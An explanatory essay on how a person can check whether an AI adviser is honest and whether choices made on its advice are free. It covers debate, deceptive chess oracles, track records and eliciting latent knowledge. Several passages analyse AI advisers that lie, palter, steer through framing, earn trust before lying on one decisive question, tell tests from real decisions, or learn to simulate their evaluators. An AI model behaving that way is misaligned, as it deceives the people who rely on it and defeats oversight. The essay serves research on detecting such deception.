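# Checking the honesty of AI advisers, and whether choices made on their advice are free

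## Two questions about an AI that gives advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a decision but leaves it to a person, who can follow the recommendation, ignore it or ask somebody else. In small matters, such as which road to take home, she soon finds out whether the advice was good. Two questions arise when the decision is large, hard to undo and beyond her ability to evaluate: whether she can find out if the adviser is honest, and whether the decision she makes on its advice is her own. Long before machines gave advice, philosophers studied the first question in the literature on lying and the second in the literature on manipulation, autonomy and consent. Answering one does not answer the other, though people easily confuse them because lying is the most familiar way to take a decision away from someone.

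### The operation case

Mara's AI adviser has her medical records and the relevant research, and it recommends an operation. She has no medical training to help her judge the recommendation, and the operation is irreversible. Before any advice, she thinks the operation has a 30% chance of benefiting her, and she will accept it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. She would therefore refuse without advice, and the advice changes her decision only if it raises her estimate by at least 20 percentage points.

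The 50% threshold summarises what Mara cares about. Let B be how much better off a successful operation would leave her than no operation, and C how much worse off an unsuccessful one would leave her. If p is the chance of success, the usual expected-value rule favours accepting when p × B is at least (1 − p) × C. A threshold of p = 0.5 implies that B = C, so Mara would mind a failed operation as much as she would welcome a successful one. A more cautious patient would have a higher threshold. At a 30% chance of success, Mara's expected loss from the operation is 0.7B − 0.3B = 0.4B.

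How much a recommendation should change Mara's estimate depends on when the adviser would make it. Suppose the adviser recommends the operation to 70% of the patients who would benefit and 30% of those who would not. Of 100 patients in Mara's position, 30 would benefit, and 21 of them would get a recommendation. The other 70 would not benefit, and 21 of them would get one too. A recommendation from this adviser should therefore raise her estimate from 30% to 50%. An adviser that recommends the operation to everybody, perhaps because a clinic earns money from each one, gives her no reason to change her estimate. The two advisers may use the same words, so Mara has to know something about how an adviser decides what to recommend before she can give its recommendation any weight.

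### Honesty and truthfulness

Honesty means saying only what one believes and not trying to create beliefs one holds to be false. Truthfulness means saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to draw this distinction for AI. It calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state any number of falsehoods.

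A speaker can also be dishonest and still tell the truth by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

Evans and colleagues' notion of honesty covers only the first half of the definition given above. They placed avoiding true but misleading statements under "broad truthfulness", which they thought desirable but too vague to enforce. The second half matters a good deal for advice, since an adviser could badly mislead Mara without saying anything it believed was false.

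They also argued that public standards should aim at truthfulness and not at honesty alone. Nobody then has to settle what an AI system believes, and developers have no loophole in systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods. This is a good argument where a third party can check the claims. It does less for Mara, because whether the operation would help her is the very thing she cannot judge. Honesty attracts her as a substitute: if she knew that the adviser was both honest and competent, she could borrow its estimate without being able to reproduce it. (Honesty without competence would be worth little to her.)

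Mara can end up with a false belief in several ways, and only some of them involve dishonesty. Suppose the adviser, like Mara, estimates her chance of benefiting at 30% but tells her, "Your chance of benefiting is 60%." That is a lie. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon gives the traditional definition: to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. If the adviser instead says the same sentence in good faith, relying on a study whose authors miscounted their patients, it has made an honest error. A transcript of the conversation would not distinguish the two cases.

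An adviser can also mislead with true statements. Mara asks whether the operation helps people like her, and the adviser answers, "Nearly all the patients go home within three days." The adviser believes this true statement, but makes it so that she will infer a success rate the adviser knows to be wrong. Philosophers call this a palter. In one of Mahon's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She had a date with the former boyfriend the night before, but she truthfully replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks.

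An adviser can also be selectively silent. Suppose it tells Mara, "The operation takes two hours and leaves a small scar," without mentioning a trial it knows of in which patients of her age gained nothing. On the traditional definition, this silence is not a lie, because a lie requires a statement. But the philosopher Joseph Ellin, in the passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. Similarly, under the definition of honesty used here, an adviser is dishonest if it keeps quiet so that Mara will believe something false. Any usable advice leaves out most of what the adviser could have said, and an adviser that omits the trial because it judges it irrelevant is not dishonest, even if it judges badly.

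### Influence, choice and consent

We need different terms to discuss whether Mara's decision is her own. Rational persuasion means influencing someone with reasons that they can weigh and that the speaker believes are good. The adviser persuades Mara rationally if it explains the trial results to her and why her case resembles those of the patients who improved.

Coercion is influence by threats or force that leave no acceptable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from coercion that puts her in a situation where she must comply to avoid harm. An adviser that controlled Mara's insurance could coerce her in the second way by threatening to cancel it unless she agreed.

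Manipulation is a kind of influence that philosophers usually contrast with both rational persuasion and coercion, though they dispute its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives everyday examples, including guilt trips, nagging and deliberately heightening a fear.

An autonomous choice is the person's own, but theories of autonomy differ on what makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes their common starting point as self-government, which means that a person is directed by considerations and desires that are not simply imposed on her from outside.

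Free will is the control over one's actions that philosophers usually think moral responsibility requires. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone brainwashes Allison during a nap into wanting to walk her dog. Nothing stops her from walking the dog, but she does not do it freely. An adviser that only talks to Mara does nothing so drastic. In the operation case, a "free choice" will mean an autonomous one.

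Consent is valid, and gives another party permission to act, when it is informed, competent and not improperly obtained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a surgeon may not carry out a substantial operation on a competent adult without valid consent, even if doctors recommend the operation and it would benefit the patient. Mara therefore gives her permission to the surgeon, although it is the adviser who influences her.

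### Honest advisers can steer, and liars can fail

Four versions of the operation case show that honesty and freedom vary separately. In each, Mara starts at 30% and needs 50%.

| | Mara's choice is free | Mara's choice is not free |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest adviser** | The adviser's estimate is 60%. It says so and gives its reasons. Mara weighs them, comes to 60% and accepts. | The adviser's estimate is 60%. It tells her that 90% of patients survive, because it predicts that "10% die" would put her off. She accepts. With the other wording she would have refused. |
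| **Dishonest adviser** | The adviser's estimate is 30%, but it says 60%. Mara does not believe it, stays at 30% and refuses. | The adviser's estimate is 30%, but it says 60%. Mara believes it, moves to 60% and accepts. |

The honest adviser that steers is the least familiar of the four. It uses framing, which means presenting the same facts in one of several equally true ways. In a standard example from medical ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Mara's adviser states a fact it believes and tries to lead her to a conclusion it also believes, so it meets both halves of the definition of honesty. But her decision still depends on the wording. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, and some would say that Mara still chooses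 autonomously. The case belongs in this cell only if a choice that depends on wording in this way is less than fully hers, and that claim needs an argument.

The failed liar is a simpler case. As Mahon points out, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Mara therefore has good grounds for getting rid of this adviser, but none for saying that it made her decision. The same would hold if she believed the lie but had already reached 60% because of her surgeon's evidence, and would have accepted no matter what the adviser said.

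Whether Mara's choice is free depends on how the advice changes her decision. Good advice is supposed to change decisions, and the honest adviser that explains its reasons also turns her refusal into an acceptance. If we tested for freedom by asking whether she would have decided differently without the advice, we would wrongly count her choice in that case as unfree.

With a perfect lie detector, Mara could find out whether her adviser was lying (the row of the table) but not whether her choice was free (the column). In practice, lying and steering probably go together more often than not, because lying is an easy way to steer people. But an adviser under pressure never to lie can still steer them through framing, emphasis and timing.

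### Why major decisions are different

People often take advice they cannot evaluate, and the results are usually acceptable. They follow a mechanic's recommendation, see whether the noise stops, and then return to that mechanic or try another. This approach depends on repetition, feedback and a way to correct mistakes, and major decisions tend to lack all three.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an early account of such decisions in her essay *Opting* (1984/85). She listed four marks: the decision transforms the person's beliefs and values, she cannot go back on it, she knows both of these things when she decides, and afterwards she goes on measuring her life against the option she rejected. King Edward VIII's abdication is one of her examples. Such decisions are rare, and a person may never face one. Mara's operation need not have all four marks, but it plainly has the second,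 because it cannot be undone.

Rarity matters because judgment improves with practice only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also make immediate and accurate feedback a condition. Mara will decide about this operation once. Her feedback may take years, and it will cover only the option she chooses. If she refuses, she will not learn what the operation would have done. If she accepts and gains nothing, she still will not know whether the adviser lied, because four patients in ten gain nothing even when an estimate of 60% is honest and accurate. Any answer would also come too late for this decision, so she has to do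 whatever checking she does before she decides.

Howard notes in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* that patients often cannot postpone transformative medical choices and can hardly imagine the results. She discusses people who had high-dose chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant for recurrent lymphoma. Beforehand, they often saw death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not consent again. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone had lied to them, and most had probably been through milder chemotherapy already. Even a fully honest adviser might be unable to convey what such a treatment is like.

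The worry would go deeper if the operation changed what Mara values. B and C, and therefore her 50% threshold, would then describe someone who no longer existed after the operation. Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul hold that such choices are a problem for ordinary rational decision-making. Critics reply that people can learn enough from testimony and statistics to choose sensibly. Marcus Arvan surveys the debate in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). The operation case avoids this issue by holding Mara's values fixed, so any remaining difficulty comes from the advice.

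A more hopeful qualification is that a decision rare in one life can be common across a population. Ullmann-Margalit makes this point about marriage in a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), and it is also true of operations. Mara has one case, but her adviser may have made the same recommendation to ten thousand people. Anyone who followed up those patients could learn things about the adviser that Mara will never learn from her own result.

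## Checking an adviser from outside: arguments, second opinions and track records

Mara has no time to learn medicine before she decides. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who is pretending to be one. Alvin Goldman gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Experts* (2001), in which two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide, without becoming an expert, which to trust more.

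The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons. In one of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you have a reason to stop believing him, even if you know nothing about cars.

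Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by other experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman's novice faces two experts. Mara starts with one, but can easily find another by asking her surgeon or a second AI system. A more important difference is that Goldman mostly wants to know which expert is more likely to be right. Since an honest error and a lie usually look the same from outside, his checks help Mara judge how far to rely on her adviser, but only indirectly whether it is honest.

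### Arguments a novice cannot follow

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, which she can. For Mara, a claim about what the operation does to the surrounding tissue is esoteric. A claim that a certain trial enrolled nobody over sixty is exoteric, provided she can read in the trial report who took part. Much of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, and Mara is also badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion, so she will rarely be able to accept it on the basis of the argument itself.

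Mara might still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose her AI adviser rebuts every point the surgeon makes against the operation, and the surgeon rebuts none of the adviser's points. Mara cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but Goldman thinks this pattern, which he calls dialectical superiority, is some evidence that the adviser knows more. He trusts quick, smooth answers less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much.

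This kind of evidence is weaker when it comes from an AI adviser. A language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not a good reply exists, so Mara learns little from its ability to answer every objection. Training can make this worse. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluators often favour flattering or persuasive responses over truthful ones, so training a model on their ratings rewards persuasion.

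### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, a way to make arguments more useful to a judge who knows less than the people or machines arguing. Suppose Mara asks whether she should have the operation. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides and exchange short statements, replying to each other for a fixed number of rounds. Mara then picks a winner.

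The proposal is mainly a method of training. Developers would reward the system that the judge picks, so that over many debates both systems get better at whatever wins. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is attacking them, this training should favour honesty. (Mara could also hold a debate just to get advice, without training anything.)

It might be easier to refute a lie than to tell one. Suppose the case for the operation has a thousand steps and one of them is false. Mara could never check them all, but the opposing system can point to the false step, so she only has to check that one. The lying system also has to keep all its later answers consistent with the falsehood, and its opponent can choose which points to challenge.

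A good opponent will also choose points that the judge can verify. If one system cites a large trial in favour of the operation, the other can reply that the trial enrolled nobody of Mara's age and tell her which page to read. Their disagreement about surgery then depends on a fact that Mara can check. An opponent also has a strong incentive to mention the trial that a dishonest adviser would leave out. Debate could therefore expose selective omissions and true but misleading statements as well as lies.

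This fails if the disagreement ends in a claim that Mara cannot check, such as what a shadow on her scan means. It also fails with obfuscated arguments, which are long and wrong but contain no error that the opponent can locate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists such arguments among the problems that a safety case built on debate must still address, even if debate gives judges a better signal. Two copies of one system may share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it. The judge may also have biases that a debater can exploit.

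Debate would not show that anyone is honest, either, because one of the two systems has to defend the worse answer, whatever it believes. At best, it would help Mara decide well without finding out whether her original adviser was honest.

### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, without such a gap in information, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer the question directly. Mara's case has such a gap, since the debaters would have read research that she has not.

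Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, consultancy, participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. Consultancy is close to Mara's situation, because she doesn't know whether her adviser is honest. Some AI models also judged debates, which matters because Mara might want to have another machine judge for her.

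| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People questioning one AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 reading a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4b reading a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

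The consultant did not improve people's accuracy. Debate did, by a statistically significant amount, but these judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it, so some of the gain may just be recovery from a poor start. People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and the small model Gemma-3-4b got significantly worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

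Liu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Without changing the evidence, they then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring the reader on an early claim, arguing fallaciously, using professional jargon or going on for longer. Across 369 judges, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so we can't infer from their figure how often a debater would come up with such tricks unprompted.

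Spotting the manipulation seemed to help judges, but only 30% of them did so. Those who correctly said which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%), but the speaking order may not be the reason. Each story had a fixed order, and the two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier.

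Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. The gap may exist only because better judges prefer physical evidence, but Mara could still easily ask both sides of a debate for claims she can look up.

### Chess advisers that may want you to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed a more controlled way to study advice from a source that may be hostile. A chess player gets advice from an AI "oracle" that is far stronger than her or her opponent. She is randomly given either a friendly oracle, which aims to make her win, or a deceptive one, which aims to make her lose. She knows the odds but not which oracle she has. A deceptive oracle is likely enough that she would do better ignoring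 all the advice than following all of it, so she can gain from the oracle only by telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The plan is to create the oracles by self-play, the method behind DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. The player would also be a machine at first, because training takes millions of games, but humans could replace it later. To see whether the player listens to the advice, the experimenters would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. They would look for the probability of a friendly oracle below which the player ignores the advice altogether. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for human use of powerful AI advisers than a threshold of 20%.

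A deceptive oracle cannot suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks strong. The best move in chess can look bizarre to a human, and a deceptive oracle could say anything the friendly one says in its own defence. The friendly oracle may therefore have to suggest a slightly weaker move that the player can recognise as good. Similarly, an honest adviser might have to offer a suspicious patient a treatment she can see is good, even if it knows of a better one. Mara could therefore end up with a worse treatment if she wrongly suspects an honest adviser.

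Miller and colleagues also suggest letting a friendly and a deceptive oracle debate in front of the player. Their paper is a proposal and reports no games. Any results would apply only imperfectly to Mara, because a chess player soon finds out who won and can play again.

### Second opinions

Suppose Mara's adviser recommends the operation to 80% of the patients who would benefit and to 20% of those who would not. Before hearing its advice, she puts the chance that the operation would help her at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A recommendation is four times as likely if the operation would help her, so it multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 7, or about 63%. That is enough for her to accept. If a second adviser is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its recommendation multiplies the odds by four again, to 48 to 7, or about 87%.

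If the second adviser is a copy of the first, she stays at 63%. Goldman gives a general argument for this, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. When adviser X has already recommended the operation, a recommendation from adviser Y multiplies Mara's odds by

P(Y recommends, given that X does and the operation would help) ÷ P(Y recommends, given that X does and it would not help).

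If Y is a copy of X, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement does not change the odds. The odds also stay the same if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as it is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence that X is right only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong.

The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If people choose their guru carefully, the size of his following is some evidence that he is worth following. A copy of an AI model has made no such choice, so the principle seems to hold in Mara's case.

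AI systems from different companies will usually fall between copies and independent advisers. Their developers use similar training methods and draw on much of the same public text, including the same medical literature. Some also train their models on the outputs of other models. Suppose that half the time, a shared influence, such as a flawed group of studies, gives all the advisers the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time. The other half of the time, they err independently. Two matching recommendations then raise Mara's confidence to about 72%, and three raise it to about 73%. Ten leave it at only 66%, because agreement among so many advisers suggests that it came from a common source. On these assumptions, no number of agreeing advisers would make her as confident as two independent ones would.

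Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three or seven AI judges. None of their group procedures significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges. When the panel consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a minority judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than one with the wrong answer was to correct it. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, which is some reason to consult different models. But the experiment did not measure how often two medical advisers recommend the same useless operation, which is what Mara would most like to know.

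Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as when two scientists run separate experiments, or can examine the first expert's reasons critically and be prepared to reject them. A surgeon who examines Mara in person offers a separate route, because some of the evidence comes from her body rather than the literature. She could also ask a second AI system to look for errors in the first one's reasoning, which should be worth more than simple agreement.

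Second opinions might also make lying harder. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking several different AI systems the same question without letting them communicate. A lie then works only if they all happen to tell the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none of them knows the others'. This argument is reasonable for questions with many possible answers but much weaker for a yes-or-no question, where there is only one possible lie and two systems that both favour surgery will agree without coordinating. Mara should therefore ask each adviser for details, such as how many patients like her improved in which trials, and compare the answers.

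### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement, since an examiner certifies people who have mastered what the examiner already accepts. They therefore have the same weakness, because ten certificates that rest on one test are little better evidence than one. The obvious credentials for an AI adviser are exam results, safety evaluations and approval from a regulator. A high score on a medical exam shows that the system can answer questions whose answers the examiners know, but not that it will tell Mara the truth when nobody knows the answer.

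An adviser's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers sponsored by drug companies need not have lied, since an interest can distort a sincere opinion.

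A biased adviser can still be useful when it advises against its interest. Suppose Mara's adviser is owned by a clinic that profits from operations. It recommends the operation to everyone who would benefit and to 80% of those who would not. Its recommendation would raise her estimate of the chance that the operation would help her only from 30% to about 35%. If it advised against the operation, she could safely refuse.

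With an AI adviser, Mara can ask who built it, who pays for it and what they gain if she accepts. The answers may not reveal an aim that the system picked up in training without its developers intending or noticing it. Goldman also worries about biases shared by a whole field, because other experts in the field cannot expose them. A few companies that all profit when people rely on AI advice might well produce such a bias.

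### Trust earned by checkable performance

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can judge some past answers without being an expert, because statements that are esoteric at one time can become exoteric, or open to anyone to check, later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, particularly if there were so many possible answers that guessing would almost never work.

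Advocates of AI advisers want to build public trust in this way. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman imagines that testing has shown which AI systems have better judgement than any human and give consistently trustworthy advice. Officials currently have wide discretion because it is hard to show that they decided irresponsibly. The interview compares them with journalists, who will be fired for inventing an interview but can get away with selective reporting because there is no agreed standard for it. If experience had clearly shown that following AI advice was wise, ignoring it could come to look as bad as falsifying accounts.

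The COVID pandemic is Shulman's main example. In his account, AI advisers would have told officials in Wuhan to raise the alarm and American politicians that it was worth spending much more on early vaccine production. Because the advice would be public, a politician could cite it to deflect blame for a controversial decision. Voters who distrusted one company's system could consult one built by people on their own side and get the same advice. Agreement between systems built by political opponents would be stronger evidence than ordinary agreement, because a shared political interest could not explain it.

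In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that trusted advisers that reason well would warn people against letting AI systems design ever more capable successors, if that is in fact dangerous, and that people could coordinate around the warning. He wants the advisers to have "shared epistemics", meaning a common foundation that lets different advisers and people trust one another's reasoning. This might well help people coordinate, but the more the advisers' methods have in common, the less their agreement shows that the methods are sound. Evidence for the methods has to come from elsewhere, such as their track record.

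Goldhaber acknowledges several problems, including that the advice may be too hard to validate and that many groups will falsely claim to have built a truthful AI. In a follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems might express about AI development. He proposes testing whether AI systems have the reasoning habits we would want in a trusted adviser.

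### The adviser that lies once

Checking answers works well against an adviser that lies fairly often. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 90% chance that her adviser is honest and a 10% chance that it lies on 5% of questions, whatever the topic. She checks 100 answers and finds no lies. An adviser that lies this often had only a 0.6% chance of passing (0.95^100), so the probability that hers is one falls below 0.1%. The same checks can't detect an adviser that lies only on the decisive question, because it passes all of them, as an honest adviser would.

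| If the alternative to an honest adviser is one that | After 10 clean checks | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies on 5% of questions | 6.2% | 0.07% | practically 0% |
| lies on 1% of questions | 9.1% | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| lies only on the decisive question | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Miller and colleagues use a simple game to show when a dishonest adviser would first give many good answers. A player may open two of many doors, one after the other, and an oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the oracle is likely enough to be friendly, the player can use the first door as a test. A friendly oracle will direct her to the great prize, and a hostile one never will, because it could not do enough damage afterwards to make up for that.

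Then they add a trap behind one of the doors. It goes off only if she opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. The hostile oracle will now give her the great prize to win her trust for the second round, so a friendly oracle can do nothing to distinguish itself. A good record is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have had to give up too much to build it. A hostile adviser that cared a great deal about Mara having the operation would be willing to give her a hundred correct answers about her diet and medication first.

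This objection assumes that the adviser can recognise the decisive question. If Mara's tests looked just like real decisions, an adviser that lied on decisive questions would have to lie on the tests too. The resemblance does not have to be perfect. Suppose the adviser mistakes only one test in a hundred for a real decision and lies on it. It then belongs in the middle row of the table, and 500 clean tests bring the probability that Mara has such an adviser below 0.1%. But a capable system with access to Mara's records might make even fewer mistakes, because it could see, for example, that a made-up patient has no appointment with a surgeon.

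*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* has a better suggestion. The examiners should ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, and should wait until the system has answered before choosing at random which answers to check. The adviser then cannot recognise the tests, because nobody has chosen them yet. A hospital could pick one in ten of the adviser's recommendations for major surgery at random and have specialists review each case thoroughly before anyone operates. The record would then consist of decisive questions. If the adviser has recommended the operation to ten thousand people, a thousand reviews would soon reveal even a modest rate of lying.

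The method fails where the adviser knows more than anyone who could check it, because the specialists must be able to work out the right answer. It would probably miss an adviser that lied to one patient in ten thousand. It is also little help with the public decisions that interest Goldhaber, since a government deciding whether to halt a technology does not have a thousand similar cases to sample.

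Mara does not need to be certain that her adviser is honest, though. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time, as before, while a dishonest one would recommend the operation whether or not it would help her. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser is dishonest, its recommendation still leaves her about 56% confident that the operation would help, and she accepts. If she puts the chance of dishonesty at 20%, her confidence is exactly 50%. At 25%, it is just under 48%, and she should refuse. Correct answers to questions that the adviser identifies as unimportant should not change her mind, however many it gives.

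## Checking honesty inside the model

Reviews by specialists stop working when the adviser knows more than the specialists do. But with an AI adviser, unlike a human expert, whoever runs it can record what happens inside it as it answers. If those recordings contain the adviser's own estimate of Mara's chances, somebody who knew how to read them could compare that estimate with what the adviser tells her. A model's latent knowledge is what it represents about the world but may not report. Some researchers look for ways to train models to report this knowledge, and others try to read it directly with lie detectors.

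### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos look good to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

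The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to correctly predict the video from a tampered camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

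Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers, and get the same score, wherever people judge correctly. If a video fools people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training data give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator, because it reproduces them.

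Mara's adviser could have the same fault. Suppose its developers rewarded it for recommendations that experienced surgeons approved of. It may have learned to report whether it expects an operation to help, or to predict what surgeons would say. An accurate prediction would still be useful to Mara, as a second opinion is. But it would not help her when the adviser detects something that surgeons miss, and she could not tell from the adviser's answers which of the two it had learned to do.

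### The impossibility result

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on this problem by the end of 2022. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) puts it in mathematical form and proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest model.

They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. In a diagram for Mara's adviser, Y is whether the operation would help a patient, and X is the patient's records. The adviser sees X and gives an answer D. An evaluator, such as a panel of surgeons, reaches a verdict E, and the adviser's training score U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Nobody observes Y directly, so no arrow runs from Y to U, and the score depends on Y only through what the evaluator can work out.

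An answer D = y is truthful if Y really is y. It is honest if y is the value that the adviser itself considers most likely:

P_A(Y = y | X) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | X) for every other value y′,

where P_A is the adviser's own probability. An adviser that puts Mara's chance at 60% is therefore honest if it answers "yes, it would help". This happens to suit Mara, whose threshold is 50%, but a more cautious patient would need the probability itself. The definition also leaves out misleading statements that are true.

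Their first result concerns an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes. Suppose surgeons are too optimistic about patients with a certain scan result, and the adviser cannot tell these patients apart. The operation would help 40 out of 100 of them, but the surgeons say it would help 70. An adviser that honestly answers "no" every time matches the surgeons in 30 cases, while one that always answers "yes" matches them in 70. Friedl and colleagues prove that, with learnable mistakes like these, every adviser that gets the best possible score is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm. If the surgeons instead got a random one in ten cases wrong, they would say "yes" to 42 of the 100 patients, and "no" would still score best.

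The main theorem covers the more favourable case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training, and that the training method does not favour one model over another when both do equally well in training. Under these conditions, the method may still produce an "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general name for the human simulator.

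| | What is true | What the surgeons conclude | Honest adviser's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patient 1 | Would help | Would help | Would help | Would help |
| Training patient 2 | Would not help | Would not help | Would not help | Would not help |
| Mara | Would not help | Would help | Would not help | Would help |

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers achieve both goals there. A model that always gives the evaluator's answer therefore gets a perfect training score, and an indifferent method gives no basis for rejecting it. But in the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this model gives the evaluator's answer instead of the one that is most likely true by its own estimate.

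The theorem proves less than the title suggests. "May produce" means only that the method doesn't rule out an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen, which could be once in a million attempts or nearly every time. The proof is short because it rests on a familiar fact, that good behaviour in the cases we check doesn't determine behaviour in other cases. The theorem does show that collecting more training data of the same kind cannot remove the risk entirely.

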